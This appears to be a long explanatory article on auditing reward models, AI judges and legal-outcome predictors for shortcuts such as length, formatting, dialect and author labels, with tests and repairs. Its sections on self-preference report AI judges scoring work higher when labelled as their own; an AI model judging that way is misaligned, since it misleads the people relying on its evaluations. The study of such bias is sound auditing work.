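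These experiments used small reward models built on a language model with 1 billion parameters. A smaller set of experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model gave closely matching results, but the researchers draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion. Each pair was missing from only five training sets, so the estimates for unseen pairs are noisy. The researchers trained the models for three passes through the data, but accuracy on new pairs was highest after one pass, then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. A developer who stopped after one pass would probably see less memorisation.

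### Do reward models overrate particular chatbots?

If a reward model only gave better chatbots higher scores, its ranking would match people's. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*, checked this for five public reward models. They had them score many chatbots' answers to 805 questions, and compared the average scores with the chatbots' ratings on Chatbot Arena. Two Arena ratings imply how often people should prefer one chatbot to the other:

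expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

The scores and ratings mostly agreed, with some exceptions. The largest was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a version of Google's Gemma 2 further trained on preference data. Its rating was 1216 and GPT-4o-mini's was 1272, so people should prefer its answers to GPT-4o-mini's about 42% of the time. The mismatch that Zhu and colleagues report for one reward model, Skywork, implies that its scores predict about 79%.

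Skywork may be rewarding a style that many chatbots share, rather than recognising Gemma. The SimPO version of Gemma had a mismatch of 0.639 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.155 for the ordinary version, which lacked the extra preference training. Other overrated chatbots had also gone through preference training, and all of them may have learned to write in a way that reward models score highly.

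Emojis seem to be part of that style. In comparisons between the two chatbots, emojis appeared 357 times in the answers Skywork preferred and 150 times in the ones it rejected. With only two chatbots, this could just mean that the overrated one used more emojis. But a reward model's only evidence of who wrote an answer is features like these, so rewarding an author can't be sharply separated from rewarding the author's style.

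### Does a reward model favour its own relatives?

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a reward model favours text from the language model it was built on. They collected answers from eight language models to 977 prompts and ranked them with reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen.

The test compared how highly the Qwen-based reward models ranked Qwen's answers with how highly the other two groups ranked them. This did not require knowing which answers were better, because if Qwen's answers were good, all three groups should have ranked them highly. Each group favoured answers from its own base model or a close relative, and the effect was slight but statistically significant.

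Training data had a similar effect. Reward models trained on preference data that included Tulu's answers ranked Tulu higher than reward models trained on other data did. But when Malik and colleagues compared reward models with the same training data, each group still favoured its own family.

A reward model from the same family as a chatbot can nonetheless be the better choice for training it. Malik and colleagues trained a Tulu chatbot that initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A Llama-based reward model with a benchmark score of 72.9 raised that average only to 54.5, while a Tulu-based one with a lower benchmark score, 67.9, raised it to 60.4. They did not test whether the bias towards text from related models affected this result.

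### Do reward models penalise a dialect?

Text can also reveal which group a writer belongs to. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 prompts from the first version of RewardBench, each with a better and a worse answer, and used software to translate the prompts and answers from mainstream American English into African American Language. The software applied rules that speakers of the dialect had checked, such as dropping "is" from "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?"

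All 17 reward models tested picked the better answer less often after translation into the dialect. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 of the models. One model correctly scored a refusal above the answer "1234" when the PIN question was in mainstream English, but scored "1234" higher in the translated version. A chatbot trained on such scores could be less safe for people who write in the dialect.

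Mire and colleagues also found that every reward model scored the mainstream version of an answer higher on average than the dialect version, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. These effects are medium to large, but dialect may not be their only cause. The translation software also respelled words to reflect pronunciation, and dialect speakers had rated the naturalness of text translated this way at only 3 out of 5. A reward model that penalises odd spelling would produce the same result.

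A second comparison avoided that problem. It used 2,365 texts that speakers of the dialect had written or spoken, mostly tweets, each paired with a human translation into mainstream English. The effects ranged from 0.34 standard deviations in favour of mainstream English to 0.65 in favour of African American Language. Six reward models significantly favoured the mainstream version, nine favoured the dialect, and two showed no clear preference.

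Both comparisons may have put the translated texts at a disadvantage, because translations tend to be less natural than originals. The second comparison is weaker still because its texts were not answers to anything, so the researchers had to leave the prompt blank. The evidence that accuracy drops is therefore stronger than the evidence that the models generally score the dialect lower, though the drop was also measured on the software's translations.

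The reward models also tended to favour replies in mainstream English when the prompt was in African American Language. Whether that is a fault depends on what the user wants, since some people may find it patronising when a chatbot imitates their dialect and others may resent being answered in a different one. Mire and colleagues say that researchers need to work on this with speakers of African American Language.

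### What happens when an AI judge sees the author's name?

When a chatbot acts as the judge, developers can also tell it the author's name. Researchers can then easily test whether authorship affects its judgment by changing only the name.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also removed the author's style. Ten language models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 sentences that none of them had written, and did this 30 times. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

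When the judges did not know who had made a selection, seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores, mostly because those selections were better. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored its own choices more than a point higher, but nearly all the other judges also rated them among the best. After Chae and colleagues corrected for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the average preference for a judge's own selections was 0.003 points, effectively zero.

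Next, they matched selections that a judge had scored about equally, half of them its own, and told the judge that each was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Each selection appeared with both labels, so half the labels were false. These are the average scores:

| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
| --- | --- | --- |
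| The judge | about 4.9 | about 4.5 |
| Another model | about 4.9 | about 4.5 |

The label changed the average score by about 0.4 points, and the true author made almost no difference. Each of the ten judges scored selections higher when the label named that judge as the author. The "own" label raised the average and the "another model" label lowered it, compared with the unlabelled scores.

Earlier experiments used the names of real chatbots. Chae and colleagues describe one by Saraf and others in which the label "Claude" raised the scores of blog posts and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever chatbot was judging. Claude therefore appeared to favour itself and Gemini to mark itself down, but the reputations of the names may have influenced both. The phrase "another language model" has no such reputation.

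A judge's preference for itself also depends on what it has been told about its identity. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to match pleasant and unpleasant words with the names "GPT" and "Gemini". When it was not told which model it was, it showed no significant preference. When it was told it was ChatGPT, 94% of its pairings favoured GPT, and when it was falsely told it was Gemini, only 0.2% did. Lehr and colleagues found similar effects when models evaluated job candidates and proposals for AI technology.

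Author labels can affect AI judges' scores even when they appear in filenames rather than in the instructions. *Same Text, Different Filename* (late 2026) tested this with 90 texts, including academic ones on economics and eigenvalues, and had judges score each text 12 times under each label. The judges slightly preferred texts labeled with a human author to those labeled with a language model, and often gave the lowest scores to texts with no informative label.

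The effect of a label also varied from text to text, often by more than this average preference. If a label raises the score of an essay on money by half a point and lowers the score of one on eigenvalues by the same amount, its average effect is zero. A researcher who checked only the average would call the judge unbiased, even though the label made both scores wrong.

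## Which tests show that a predictor relies on a shortcut?

An auditor has to show that the data contain a feature that predicts the verdict without being part of the merits, and that the trained model uses that feature. Some tests can show only the first. It makes sense to start with tests that need only the dataset and its documentation, and to collect new human judgments last because they cost the most.

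### Dating every input field

An auditor lists every field the model receives and records who created it, when, and whether that person already knew the verdict. A field fails if the version in the dataset did not exist when someone would have needed the prediction. The version matters because a field's contents can change while its name stays the same. In LIAR, for example, the speakers' records include the rating to be predicted.

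A failed check shows that the verdict could have reached the input, but not how much the model gains from it. To measure the gain, researchers also need the earlier version, which Medvedeva and colleagues had for the Strasbourg cases. Even if every field passes, the data may contain shortcuts that were there from the start, such as the judge's name or an answer's length.

The auditor should also find out how people produced the labels. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied benchmarks for AI judges that read the log of an AI agent's failed task and name the step where it went wrong. The makers of one benchmark, Who&When Pro, first chose which step would be faulty, then gave the agent an instruction that caused an error there and let it continue. In the logs of one agent, ALFAgent, this method left the steps after the error without written reasoning, so the last step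 with reasoning is the faulty one in 310 of 311 logs.

### Predicting the verdict from part of the input

A partial-input baseline tests how much of the verdict a model can predict without information it should need. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure in four steps:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
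3. Train a new model from scratch on the shortened training examples.
4. Test it on the shortened test examples.

To test a preference predictor, an auditor might keep the two answers and drop the prompt. A cue-only baseline uses only one feature, such as the lengths of the answers or the judges' surnames.

Much of the evidence about this test comes from natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Nobody should be able to answer from the hypothesis alone. But on the SNLI dataset, where guessing would be right about a third of the time, Feng and colleagues' model scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone, compared with 88.3% from both sentences. The people who wrote the hypotheses had habits, such as often using "no" and "sleeping"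 when they needed a contradiction.

#### What a strong score leaves open

A high score from a model trained on partial inputs shows that the data contain a shortcut, but not that a model trained on full inputs uses it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model trained on both sentences uses the same shortcut. They chose examples that a simple model could solve, mostly from one sentence, and edited the other sentence so that the correct label changed. One researcher wrote the edits, and the other labelled the edited examples without knowing the intended answer. A model that ignored the edited sentence would have kept its old answer and been wrong.

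Half of the 600 edited examples came from SNLI. On these, the full model's accuracy was 76% to 90% for five of the six kinds of edit, so it clearly used the premise. Its accuracy was only 42% on the sixth kind, which changed a neutral example into an entailment. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples was 91%. The shortcut may explain some of the difference, but the edited examples may also have been harder.

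A high score from a cue-only baseline can also mean that the labels follow a convention. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that only 11.1% of the failures in one benchmark had a decisive faulty step that researchers could confirm by replaying the task. For the rest, the label was usually the step where the agent gave up, so a rule that always picked the last step was nearly always right. Similarly, researchers coded withdrawn tribunal claims as losses, so a model that recognises withdrawals has learned that coding rule rather than why claims fail.

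#### What a weak score leaves open

A dataset can contain a shortcut even if a model trained only on its hypotheses scores poorly. Feng and colleagues showed this by replacing every premise in SNLI with the name of the correct label and including each hypothesis three times, once with each label. A model trained only on hypotheses could do no better than guess, while a model given both the premise and the hypothesis could score 100% by reading the label from the premise.

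A premise-only baseline would have caught that leak, so they used code words to split the label between the two sentences. A in the premise and B in the hypothesis meant "entailment", A and F meant "contradiction", and A and D meant "neutral". Other combinations of letters encoded the labels in the same way. Neither code word predicts the label alone, so both partial-input baselines fail, but the two together always reveal it.

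Real data contain milder versions. When Feng and colleagues added just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. If that noun is "camera", for example, a hypothesis that says a child is crying is probably false, because people in SNLI who face a camera are often smiling. The baseline that used only the hypothesis could not detect this pattern.

#### Testing the full model

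The auditor could also run the original model on inputs with one part deleted, but the model may then behave oddly because its training data contained no incomplete inputs. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) instead swapped one part for the same part of a randomly chosen example. For instance, a premise about a barking dog might be paired with a hypothesis about men shuffling around, which makes "neutral" the right answer. They counted how often the model changed its answer, using only examples it had not already labeled "neutral" or the equivalent. They confirmed by hand that the answer should change in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset.

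Whether models relied on one part of the input depended mainly on the dataset. Higher accuracy did not guarantee that a model used both parts. With more worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 became more accurate but changed its answer less often after a swap. As with the shuffled maths questions, a model could also pass the test just by checking whether the two parts match.

### Holding out judges, authors, raters and periods

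If researchers split their data at random, the same judge or rater usually appears in both the training and the test set. In a grouped hold-out, the auditor reserves all cases from certain groups for testing. For comparison, the auditor also trains a model on a random split with the same number of training cases.

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested whether models learn the habits of the people who wrote the examples in three language datasets. The text often revealed who had written it, and giving a model the writer's identity could improve its predictions. In two of the three datasets, the researchers found evidence that models had learned the writers' habits. The risk is greatest when a few people write most of the examples. Geva and colleagues recommend having different people write the training and test examples.

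A lower score on new groups shows that some of what the model learned does not carry over to them, but the new judges may also simply have harder cases. To check this, the auditor can replace some training cases with an equal number of a new judge's cases, then test on the rest of that judge's cases. If accuracy recovers, difficulty alone can't explain the drop. The model needed information about that judge, though this may include proper grounds for a decision, such as the rules for the type of claim the judge usually hears.

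An equal score on held-out groups rules out only reliance on cues that differ between those groups. If nearly all raters like long answers, a model that relies on length will do just as well with new raters. Holding out one kind of group also doesn't test for cues tied to another kind. Verhoeven and colleagues held out users, for example, but the same chatbots wrote the answers in the training and test sets.

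Testing on a later period has the same limits, and a drop in performance is harder to interpret because the law, the cases and the court's wording may all have changed.

### Scoring the cases where the cue is wrong

The next test divides the held-out cases by whether the cue correctly predicts the actual verdict. In an invented set of 1,000 preference pairs, people chose the longer answer 700 times. The table compares a rule that always picks the longer answer with two reward models.

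| Predictor | Longer answer won (700 pairs) | Shorter answer won (300 pairs) | All pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Model A | 95% | 25% | 74% |
| Model B | 74% | 74% | 74% |

The two models have the same overall accuracy, four points above the length rule. But model A picks the longer answer in 890 pairs, correctly in 665 and incorrectly in 225. In the 300 pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, it is right only 25% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The margin of error on that 25% is about five points.

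Xu and Gao's version of this test counts gains and losses. Gains are the cases that the model gets right and the cue-only rule gets wrong, and losses are the reverse:

model's accuracy − rule's accuracy = share of gains − share of losses

Model A has 75 gains and 35 losses, while model B has 222 gains and 182 losses. Both get 40 more pairs right than the rule does, but model A rarely departs from it.

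The auditor should report the cases that only the shortcut gets right, as well as those that only the model gets right. In one set of 168 failed agent runs, the shortcut was to always pick the final step as the faulty one. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 60% of the runs where the shortcut failed, but missed it in 39 runs where the shortcut succeeded. Overall, GPT-4.1's accuracy was seven percentage points lower than the shortcut's.

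Splitting the cases also shows how much a ranking depends on the share of each kind of case. If the longer answer won only half the time, model A would score 60% and model B would still score 74%. Xu and Gao found a real tie of this kind in another benchmark for locating errors. GPT-4.1 and a simple classifier that reads one turn of the log at a time each located 82 of 163 errors, but only 36 were located by both. The classifier did better on errors that researchers had inserted (65.7% to 48.1%), and GPT-4.1 did better on natural ones (54.5% to 20.0%). They tied only because about two thirds of the errors were inserted.

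#### Does the 25% prove that model A uses length?

Model A's pattern doesn't show that it relies on length, because longer answers may be better. Suppose the longer answer is better in 89% of pairs, and raters pick the better answer 75% of the time, whatever its length. A model that ignored length and always recognised the better answer would then agree with raters in 96% of the pairs where they preferred the longer answer and 27% of the others, almost exactly as model A does. Agreement would be low in the second group because most verdicts in favour of shorter answers would be raters' mistakes.

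A link that strong is unusual, but a weaker one is plausible. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that thorough answers tend to be longer, and that users sometimes ask for detail. In some data the link is even stronger. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared texts that a language model had written to different standards of quality, and the better text was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons. Data like this gives an auditor almost no cases on which to run this test.

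If a model does equally well on both groups, it probably doesn't depend much on that cue, but the auditor has to repeat the test for every other cue. The single-condition tests for the invented pension benefit were a stricter version of this test.

### Editing the cue

Counterfactual edits can show whether a trained model uses a cue. An auditor could, for example, replace the judge's name in a case file, or make an answer wordier without adding content, as in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. If only the cue has changed, any change in the output must come from the cue.

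#### Edits that change too much

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared two rewritten versions of each answer because a rewrite also changes features it was not meant to change. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows how misleading a single rewrite can be, using film reviews scored by a reward model. One review was full of typing errors and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it so that it no longer began with a vowel, which should not affect its quality, but also corrected the typing errors, and the score rose to −5.6. An auditor comparing the two scores would conclude that the reward model gives lower scores to reviews that begin with a vowel.

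A second rewrite made the review begin with a vowel again, and its score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero, because neither contains typing errors. Across many reviews, as the researchers added more typing errors to those beginning with a vowel, the estimate from a single rewrite became increasingly wrong, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

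Reber and colleagues then tested public reward models. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers gave a much larger effect of length than their method did. They suggest that length bias may come mainly from such naive comparisons. But the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred long answers far more often than people did, even with two rewrites.

Rewriting twice works only if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions. Length is a difficult case because a language model may add facts or mistakes when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens the answer. These changes then differ between the two versions and don't cancel. People therefore need to check whether the merits have changed, ideally without knowing which version is which, as Srikanth and Rudinger's second researcher did.

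#### Edits that change too little

An edit can also leave the cue partly in place. Xu and Gao reworded the faulty steps in ALFAgent's logs, which hardly affected the accuracy of GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5. But a simple classifier that had learned the original wording still found the faulty step in 273 of 285 reworded logs. Running a cue-only baseline on the edited data, as they did, shows whether the edit has removed the cue.

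The researchers also tested whether AI judges relied on the point where ALFAgent's reasoning stops. They filled the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning, which moved the stopping point to the end of the log but left the error where it was. This edit lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 9 for Claude Sonnet 5. Language models that the researchers trained on ALFAgent's labels located at least 99.7% of the errors before the edit, 41 points more than GPT-4.1, but their accuracy fell by between 31 and 99 points after it.

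Part of that loss could have come from the extra text. As a control, the same text was added for one of these models that had not been trained on the labels, which lost 4.5 points, and for the simple classifier, which could not use the stopping point and lost 9 points. The added text therefore explains at most 9 points of the loss.

When the cue moved, at most 8.4% of the trained models' answers moved with it from the old stopping point to the new one. Most of the other wrong answers were at other points after the error. The loss of accuracy showed that the models depended on the cue, but an auditor who counted only the answers that moved with it would have concluded that they barely used it.

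### Collecting new human verdicts without the cue

Even a well-made edit to a cue doesn't show whether the model is making a mistake, because people may respond to the cue too and may have good reason to. The auditor can compare the model's choices with new verdicts from people who cannot use the cue. Some cues are easy to hide. For example, the auditor can remove the names of chatbots and put both answers in the same layout.

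Because readers can see how long a text is, researchers can test for length bias by making the texts equally long or reversing which is longer. *JudgmentBench* reversed the lengths. The better text had been longer in nearly all of the original comparisons, so the researchers had a language model write a new rival that was longer than the better text. Twelve of the original raters made 300 judgments between the better text and the new rival. Each rater had already compared the original pair, so the researchers could match the old and new choices. They caution that the comparison can't separate length bias from real differences in quality. The rival was a new text, so it may have differed from the old one in more than length.

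The auditor could settle the question about model A by editing the answers to equal length and having new raters judge the 300 pairs in which the shorter answer had won. If most of those verdicts were mistakes, as in the example where the longer answer is better in 89% of pairs, the new raters would choose the original winner only about 39% of the time. If they chose it 80% of the time, most of model A's disagreements with the original raters would be its own errors, and length would be the likely cause. The auditor should also include some of the other 700 pairs for comparison, because raters reverse some verdicts on any set of pairs.

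The test is much weaker for courts. Researchers can give lawyers a case file without the judge's name or the defendant's photograph, but the lawyers' opinions are not the court's verdict.

When the new verdicts match the model's, they support its choices on those cases but not how it reached them. For example, a model that favours jargon will match the verdicts of people who never saw any jargon, as long as the answers with jargon were also more accurate.

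### What do explanation methods add?

The tests so far compare a model's outputs, whereas explanation methods estimate which parts of an input, or which concepts inside the model, produced an output. *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction* (Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh, 2024) tests three of these methods on a model that predicts rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. For each article of the European Convention on Human Rights, the model predicts whether the Court found a violation, rejected a claimed violation, or did not have to consider the article.

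Two of the methods gave each paragraph of the facts an importance score. Integrated Gradients starts from a blank input, gradually changes it into the real one, and adds up each word's effect on the output. Contrastive Explanations estimates which paragraphs led the model to one outcome rather than a specified alternative. The researchers compared these scores with the paragraphs that the Court cited in its rulings. The correlations were between 0.003 and 0.094 in size, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

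In one child custody case, the model correctly predicted that the Court would find no violation of the right to a fair trial. The paragraph with the highest contrastive score described the father's failure to submit documents, which supported this outcome. The paragraph with the second-highest score described the mother's refusal to cooperate with supervised meetings, which the researchers read as support for a violation. A lawyer could not tell from this ranking why the model predicted no violation.

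The third method, concept erasure, changes the model's internal representation of a case so that a simple classifier can no longer detect a legal concept in it. If the model relies on the concept, its predictions should get worse. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found no statistically significant drop in performance after erasing any concept and concluded that such models are not reliably grounded in legal reasoning.

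These results are only modest evidence for that conclusion, though it may be right. A low correlation can mean that the model ignores the Court's grounds, that the explanation method describes the model badly, or that a list of cited paragraphs is a poor record of the grounds. The model also correctly identified only 87 of the 842 rejected claims.

The erasure test has further problems. The largest loss was 0.26 on a scale where a perfect score is 1, which would be serious if real. The reported accuracies suggest test sets of only a few dozen cases, too few to detect even fairly large effects. The classifier often could not detect the concept even before the erasure, so in those cases there was little to erase.

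Explanations are particularly unreliable when an auditor doesn't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models to use planted shortcuts. Three types of explanation failed to reveal the shortcuts to users who didn't already know about them, especially when the shortcut was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Methods that highlight parts of the input could also suggest that a model used a shortcut when it did not.

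*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. It measured how much information explanations contain about whether an image model uses a shortcut, and found a significant amount even when nobody had specified the shortcut in advance. Both findings can be true, because an explanation can contain information that a person can't use. An auditor can still use explanations to decide which cues to edit.

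### Searching for shortcuts nobody has suspected

Most of these tests require the auditor to name a cue first. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search and then used edits to test what it found:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a one-line program that returns "true" or "false" for any text.
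2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the programs, and the system removes duplicates.
3. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label in one part of the data and again in a part held back for confirmation.
4. The system runs the trained model on examples where the pattern is present but the correct label is a different one. It keeps the pattern if the model still predicts the associated label unusually often.
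5. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited example without knowing the intended answer.
6. The system counts the pattern as used if the edits lower the model's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average, and the drop is statistically significant.

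They tested the method on MNLI, another language-inference dataset, with two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. The search narrowed 625 candidate patterns to ten, and the edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Shared words had the largest effect. When the two sentences had more than two words in common, both models were more likely to predict "entailment", and removing the overlap lowered that probability by about 15 points. BERT used three patterns that RoBERTa did not, a difference that correlations in the data could not have revealed, because both models had trained on the same data.

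The pattern with the strongest correlation was a word such as "always" in the premise together with one such as "never" in the hypothesis. It multiplied the odds of "contradiction" by ten, but it failed the test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a strong correlation in the data does not mean a model uses it. They are right in general, but this result is weak evidence, because the test had only 27 edited examples and BERT's average drop, 7.4 points, was larger than for two of the patterns that passed. With more examples, this pattern might have passed too.

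Faulty edits may also explain part of the effect measured for some confirmed patterns. A human reviewer checked 50 of the edited language-inference examples and found that five had narrowed or softened the original, for instance by changing "never" to "rarely". A model is right to become less confident of a contradiction after such a change. If one edit in ten did this, and each lowered the probability by 70 points, the average would fall by 7 points, about as much as for the weakest patterns that passed. The edits often removed several patterns at once, so the drop for any one pattern is an upper limit on its own effect.

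Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the method on film reviews labeled positive or negative. The search found words such as "superb" and "terrible", which correlated strongly with the labels. The edits confirmed no shortcuts among the 13 patterns that had enough examples to test. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because such words express the opinion that the model is supposed to detect. An edit that preserves the opinion has to express it in other words, and the model evidently detected it in those too.

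#### What the search found in RewardBench 2

The search was also run on the six parts of the RewardBench 2 benchmark, using only the discovery and statistical steps, without testing a reward model.

In the Focus subset, 82% of answers longer than 300 words were rejected, compared with about 42% of shorter answers, a figure implied by the reported odds ratio. Answers with more than three bullet points were also more likely to be rejected. In the factuality questions, 47% of answers with section headings were preferred, compared with about 24% of the rest. In mathematics, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" strongly predicted that an answer was preferred.

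These patterns come from RewardBench 2, a test, so they show how a reward model could score well on it for the wrong reasons. Ravuru and Srivastava describe the results as recovering known biases of reward models, but the search can't show that any reward model has those biases. In the Focus subset, a reward model that favours length would do worse.

Some of the patterns may also be part of what makes an answer good. In the safety questions, an apology was one of the strongest signs of a preferred answer. A chatbot that correctly refuses a harmful request will often apologise, so the apology accompanies the behaviour the questions are meant to test. A reward model that relied on the apology alone would still be using a shortcut, because it would also reward apologetic refusals of harmless requests.

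In the part that checks whether answers follow precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. Like a weak partial-input score, this result doesn't show that the data is free of shortcuts. The search can find only patterns that fit into a short program, such as word counts and fixed phrases, and would miss a shortcut based on tone or style.

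## Does removing the cue repair the predictor?

After an audit finds a shortcut, developers can delete the cue from the data or train the model not to use it. Neither step guarantees that the model will instead base its predictions on the merits of the item being judged.

Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) tried both on the Court's rulings in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*. In one dataset, half of the 7,100 training cases were violations. But 2,608 of the 3,549 non-violations were complaints that the Court had declared inadmissible, and those documents have a different layout. Their facts section opens with a stock sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. In full judgments this information is in a separate procedure section, which the dataset left out, so the word "represented" appeared in 68% of non-violations and only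 17% of violations. Paragraph numbers were another clue, because the facts start later in a full judgment. The same difference in layout may explain why Medvedeva and colleagues' neural networks did so well on the opening paragraphs of final rulings.

A neural network trained on the original text had a macro-F1 of 81.2 (out of 100). When the researchers deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases only, its score fell to 51.2, close to guessing. A network trained without the numbers scored 82.7, so the first network had relied on the numbers but didn't need them to score well. However, the stock sentence was still in the text, and the new network may have relied on that instead.

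### Training a network to forget

To find more cues, Santosh and colleagues trained very simple decision trees to predict the outcome from single words. They collected the words the trees used, deleted them, trained new trees, and repeated this several times. A co-author who is an expert on the Court then sorted the collected words into legally relevant ones and distractions. Sorting words is much less work than marking passages in thousands of cases.

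The expert counted a word as relevant if it could, on its own, enter into legal reasoning. "Represented", "national" and "lawyer" failed this test, which seems reasonable. But for the task of predicting which article the Court would find violated, the expert also listed "arrested" and "detained" as distractions, even though the right to liberty is largely about detention.

The researchers then used adversarial training to discourage the network from encoding these words, the accused country or the length of the text. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the text into a list of numbers, and a classifier predicts the verdict from that list. Further classifiers, called discriminators, try to work out the distracting cues from the same list. Each discriminator learns to reduce its own errors, while the encoder learns to minimise

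verdict loss − *λ* × discriminator loss

where *λ* sets how strongly the encoder works against the discriminators. If the training succeeds, the list of numbers still helps to predict the verdict but no longer reveals the country.

To see whether the network now relied on better evidence, the researchers compared it with paragraphs that legal experts had marked as relevant. If an expert had marked five paragraphs in a case, they took the five with the most influence on the prediction and counted how many matched. The table shows the results for two tasks, with all scores out of 100:

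| Training | Any violation: match with expert | Any violation: macro-F1 | Violation of each claimed article: match with expert | Violation of each claimed article: macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (random paragraphs) | 28.2 | – | 36.7 | – |
| Original text | 29.7 | 81.2 | 41.4 | 68.2 |
| Without paragraph numbers | 31.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 67.3 |
| Also adversarial training on all cues | 34.5 | 81.5 | 44.9 | 69.3 |

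Accuracy barely changed. Agreement with the experts improved by about three points over the network without paragraph numbers, but only the improvement on the first task was statistically significant. Most of the paragraphs that influenced the final network were still ones the experts had not marked. These figures come from a few dozen cases and depend on Integrated Gradients, an explanation method that may describe the network badly. Santosh and colleagues suspect that the network had come to rely on other distracting cues that their procedure could not find.

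Later work has not closed the gap. The survey *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models* (2023) called the improvement marginal. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), a legal expert read the passages that two extraction methods had identified as the grounds for models' predictions on Strasbourg cases. The expert found most of them unconvincing, partly because many were fragments that cut off key facts mid-sentence.

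### Why deleting a field often fails

Other features often carry the same information as the deleted one, as may have happened with the flagged phrases in the tribunal summaries. Suppose a case description reads, "The applicant, a Polish national, sued in the Kraków Regional Court and won 2,000 zlotys." Deleting "Polish" leaves a Polish city, a Polish court and the Polish currency. A model can use these without knowing any geography, by learning that "Kraków" and "zlotys" go with the same outcomes that "Polish" did.

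An invented example shows how little deletion can achieve. A court hears 500 cases against country A, of which 80% are violations, and 500 against country B, of which 40% are. A model that knows only the country predicts "violation" for A and "no violation" for B, and is right 70% of the time. A model that knows nothing always predicts "violation" and is right 60% of the time. Now delete the country's name, but suppose that a town, an institution, a currency and a typical surname each appear in half of the descriptions, independently of one another and of the outcome. At least one of the four appears in

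1 − (1/2)⁴ = 94%

of the descriptions, so the model can still be right 69.4% of the time. Deleting all the surnames as well only reduces this to 68.8%.

Santosh and colleagues trained decision trees to predict which rights an applicant would claim the state had violated. They repeatedly deleted the most predictive words, but the trees' accuracy hardly fell, because there were always other words on the same topic.

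Adversarial training should handle substitute cues better, since it penalises the encoder for revealing the country in any way. But it can only hide the country from the discriminator used in training, and a stronger one might still predict it. Santosh and colleagues do not report whether a new classifier trained afterwards could recover the country.

### Four repairs for reward models

Researchers have tried several other repairs on reward models and often test them on RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs that vary in style. In its hard pairs, the worse answer has the more attractive length or formatting, so a reward model that relies on style does worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

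#### Giving less weight to suspicious pairs

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, reduce the influence of training pairs in which the reward model's preference depends on presentation. Fixed rules remove formatting, padding or stock phrases from the chosen answer while trying to keep its content. The training program then measures how much the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one changes, and gives the pair a weight of

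max(0.1, 1 − average change in the lead − flip penalty)

The flip penalty applies when the edited answer scores below the rejected one. If the chosen answer leads by 0.9 before the edit and 0.6 after it, the pair's weight is 0.7. If the 0.9 lead becomes a deficit of 0.2, the weight is 0.1. A well-formatted answer that would have kept its lead without the formatting keeps its full weight, which it might lose under a rule that discards formatted winners.

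On the hard pairs, where style favors the wrong response, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model with 4 billion parameters and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. Accuracy on the easy pairs stayed at about 90% to 91%. The smaller model went from being misled by style on the hard pairs to doing no better than guessing.

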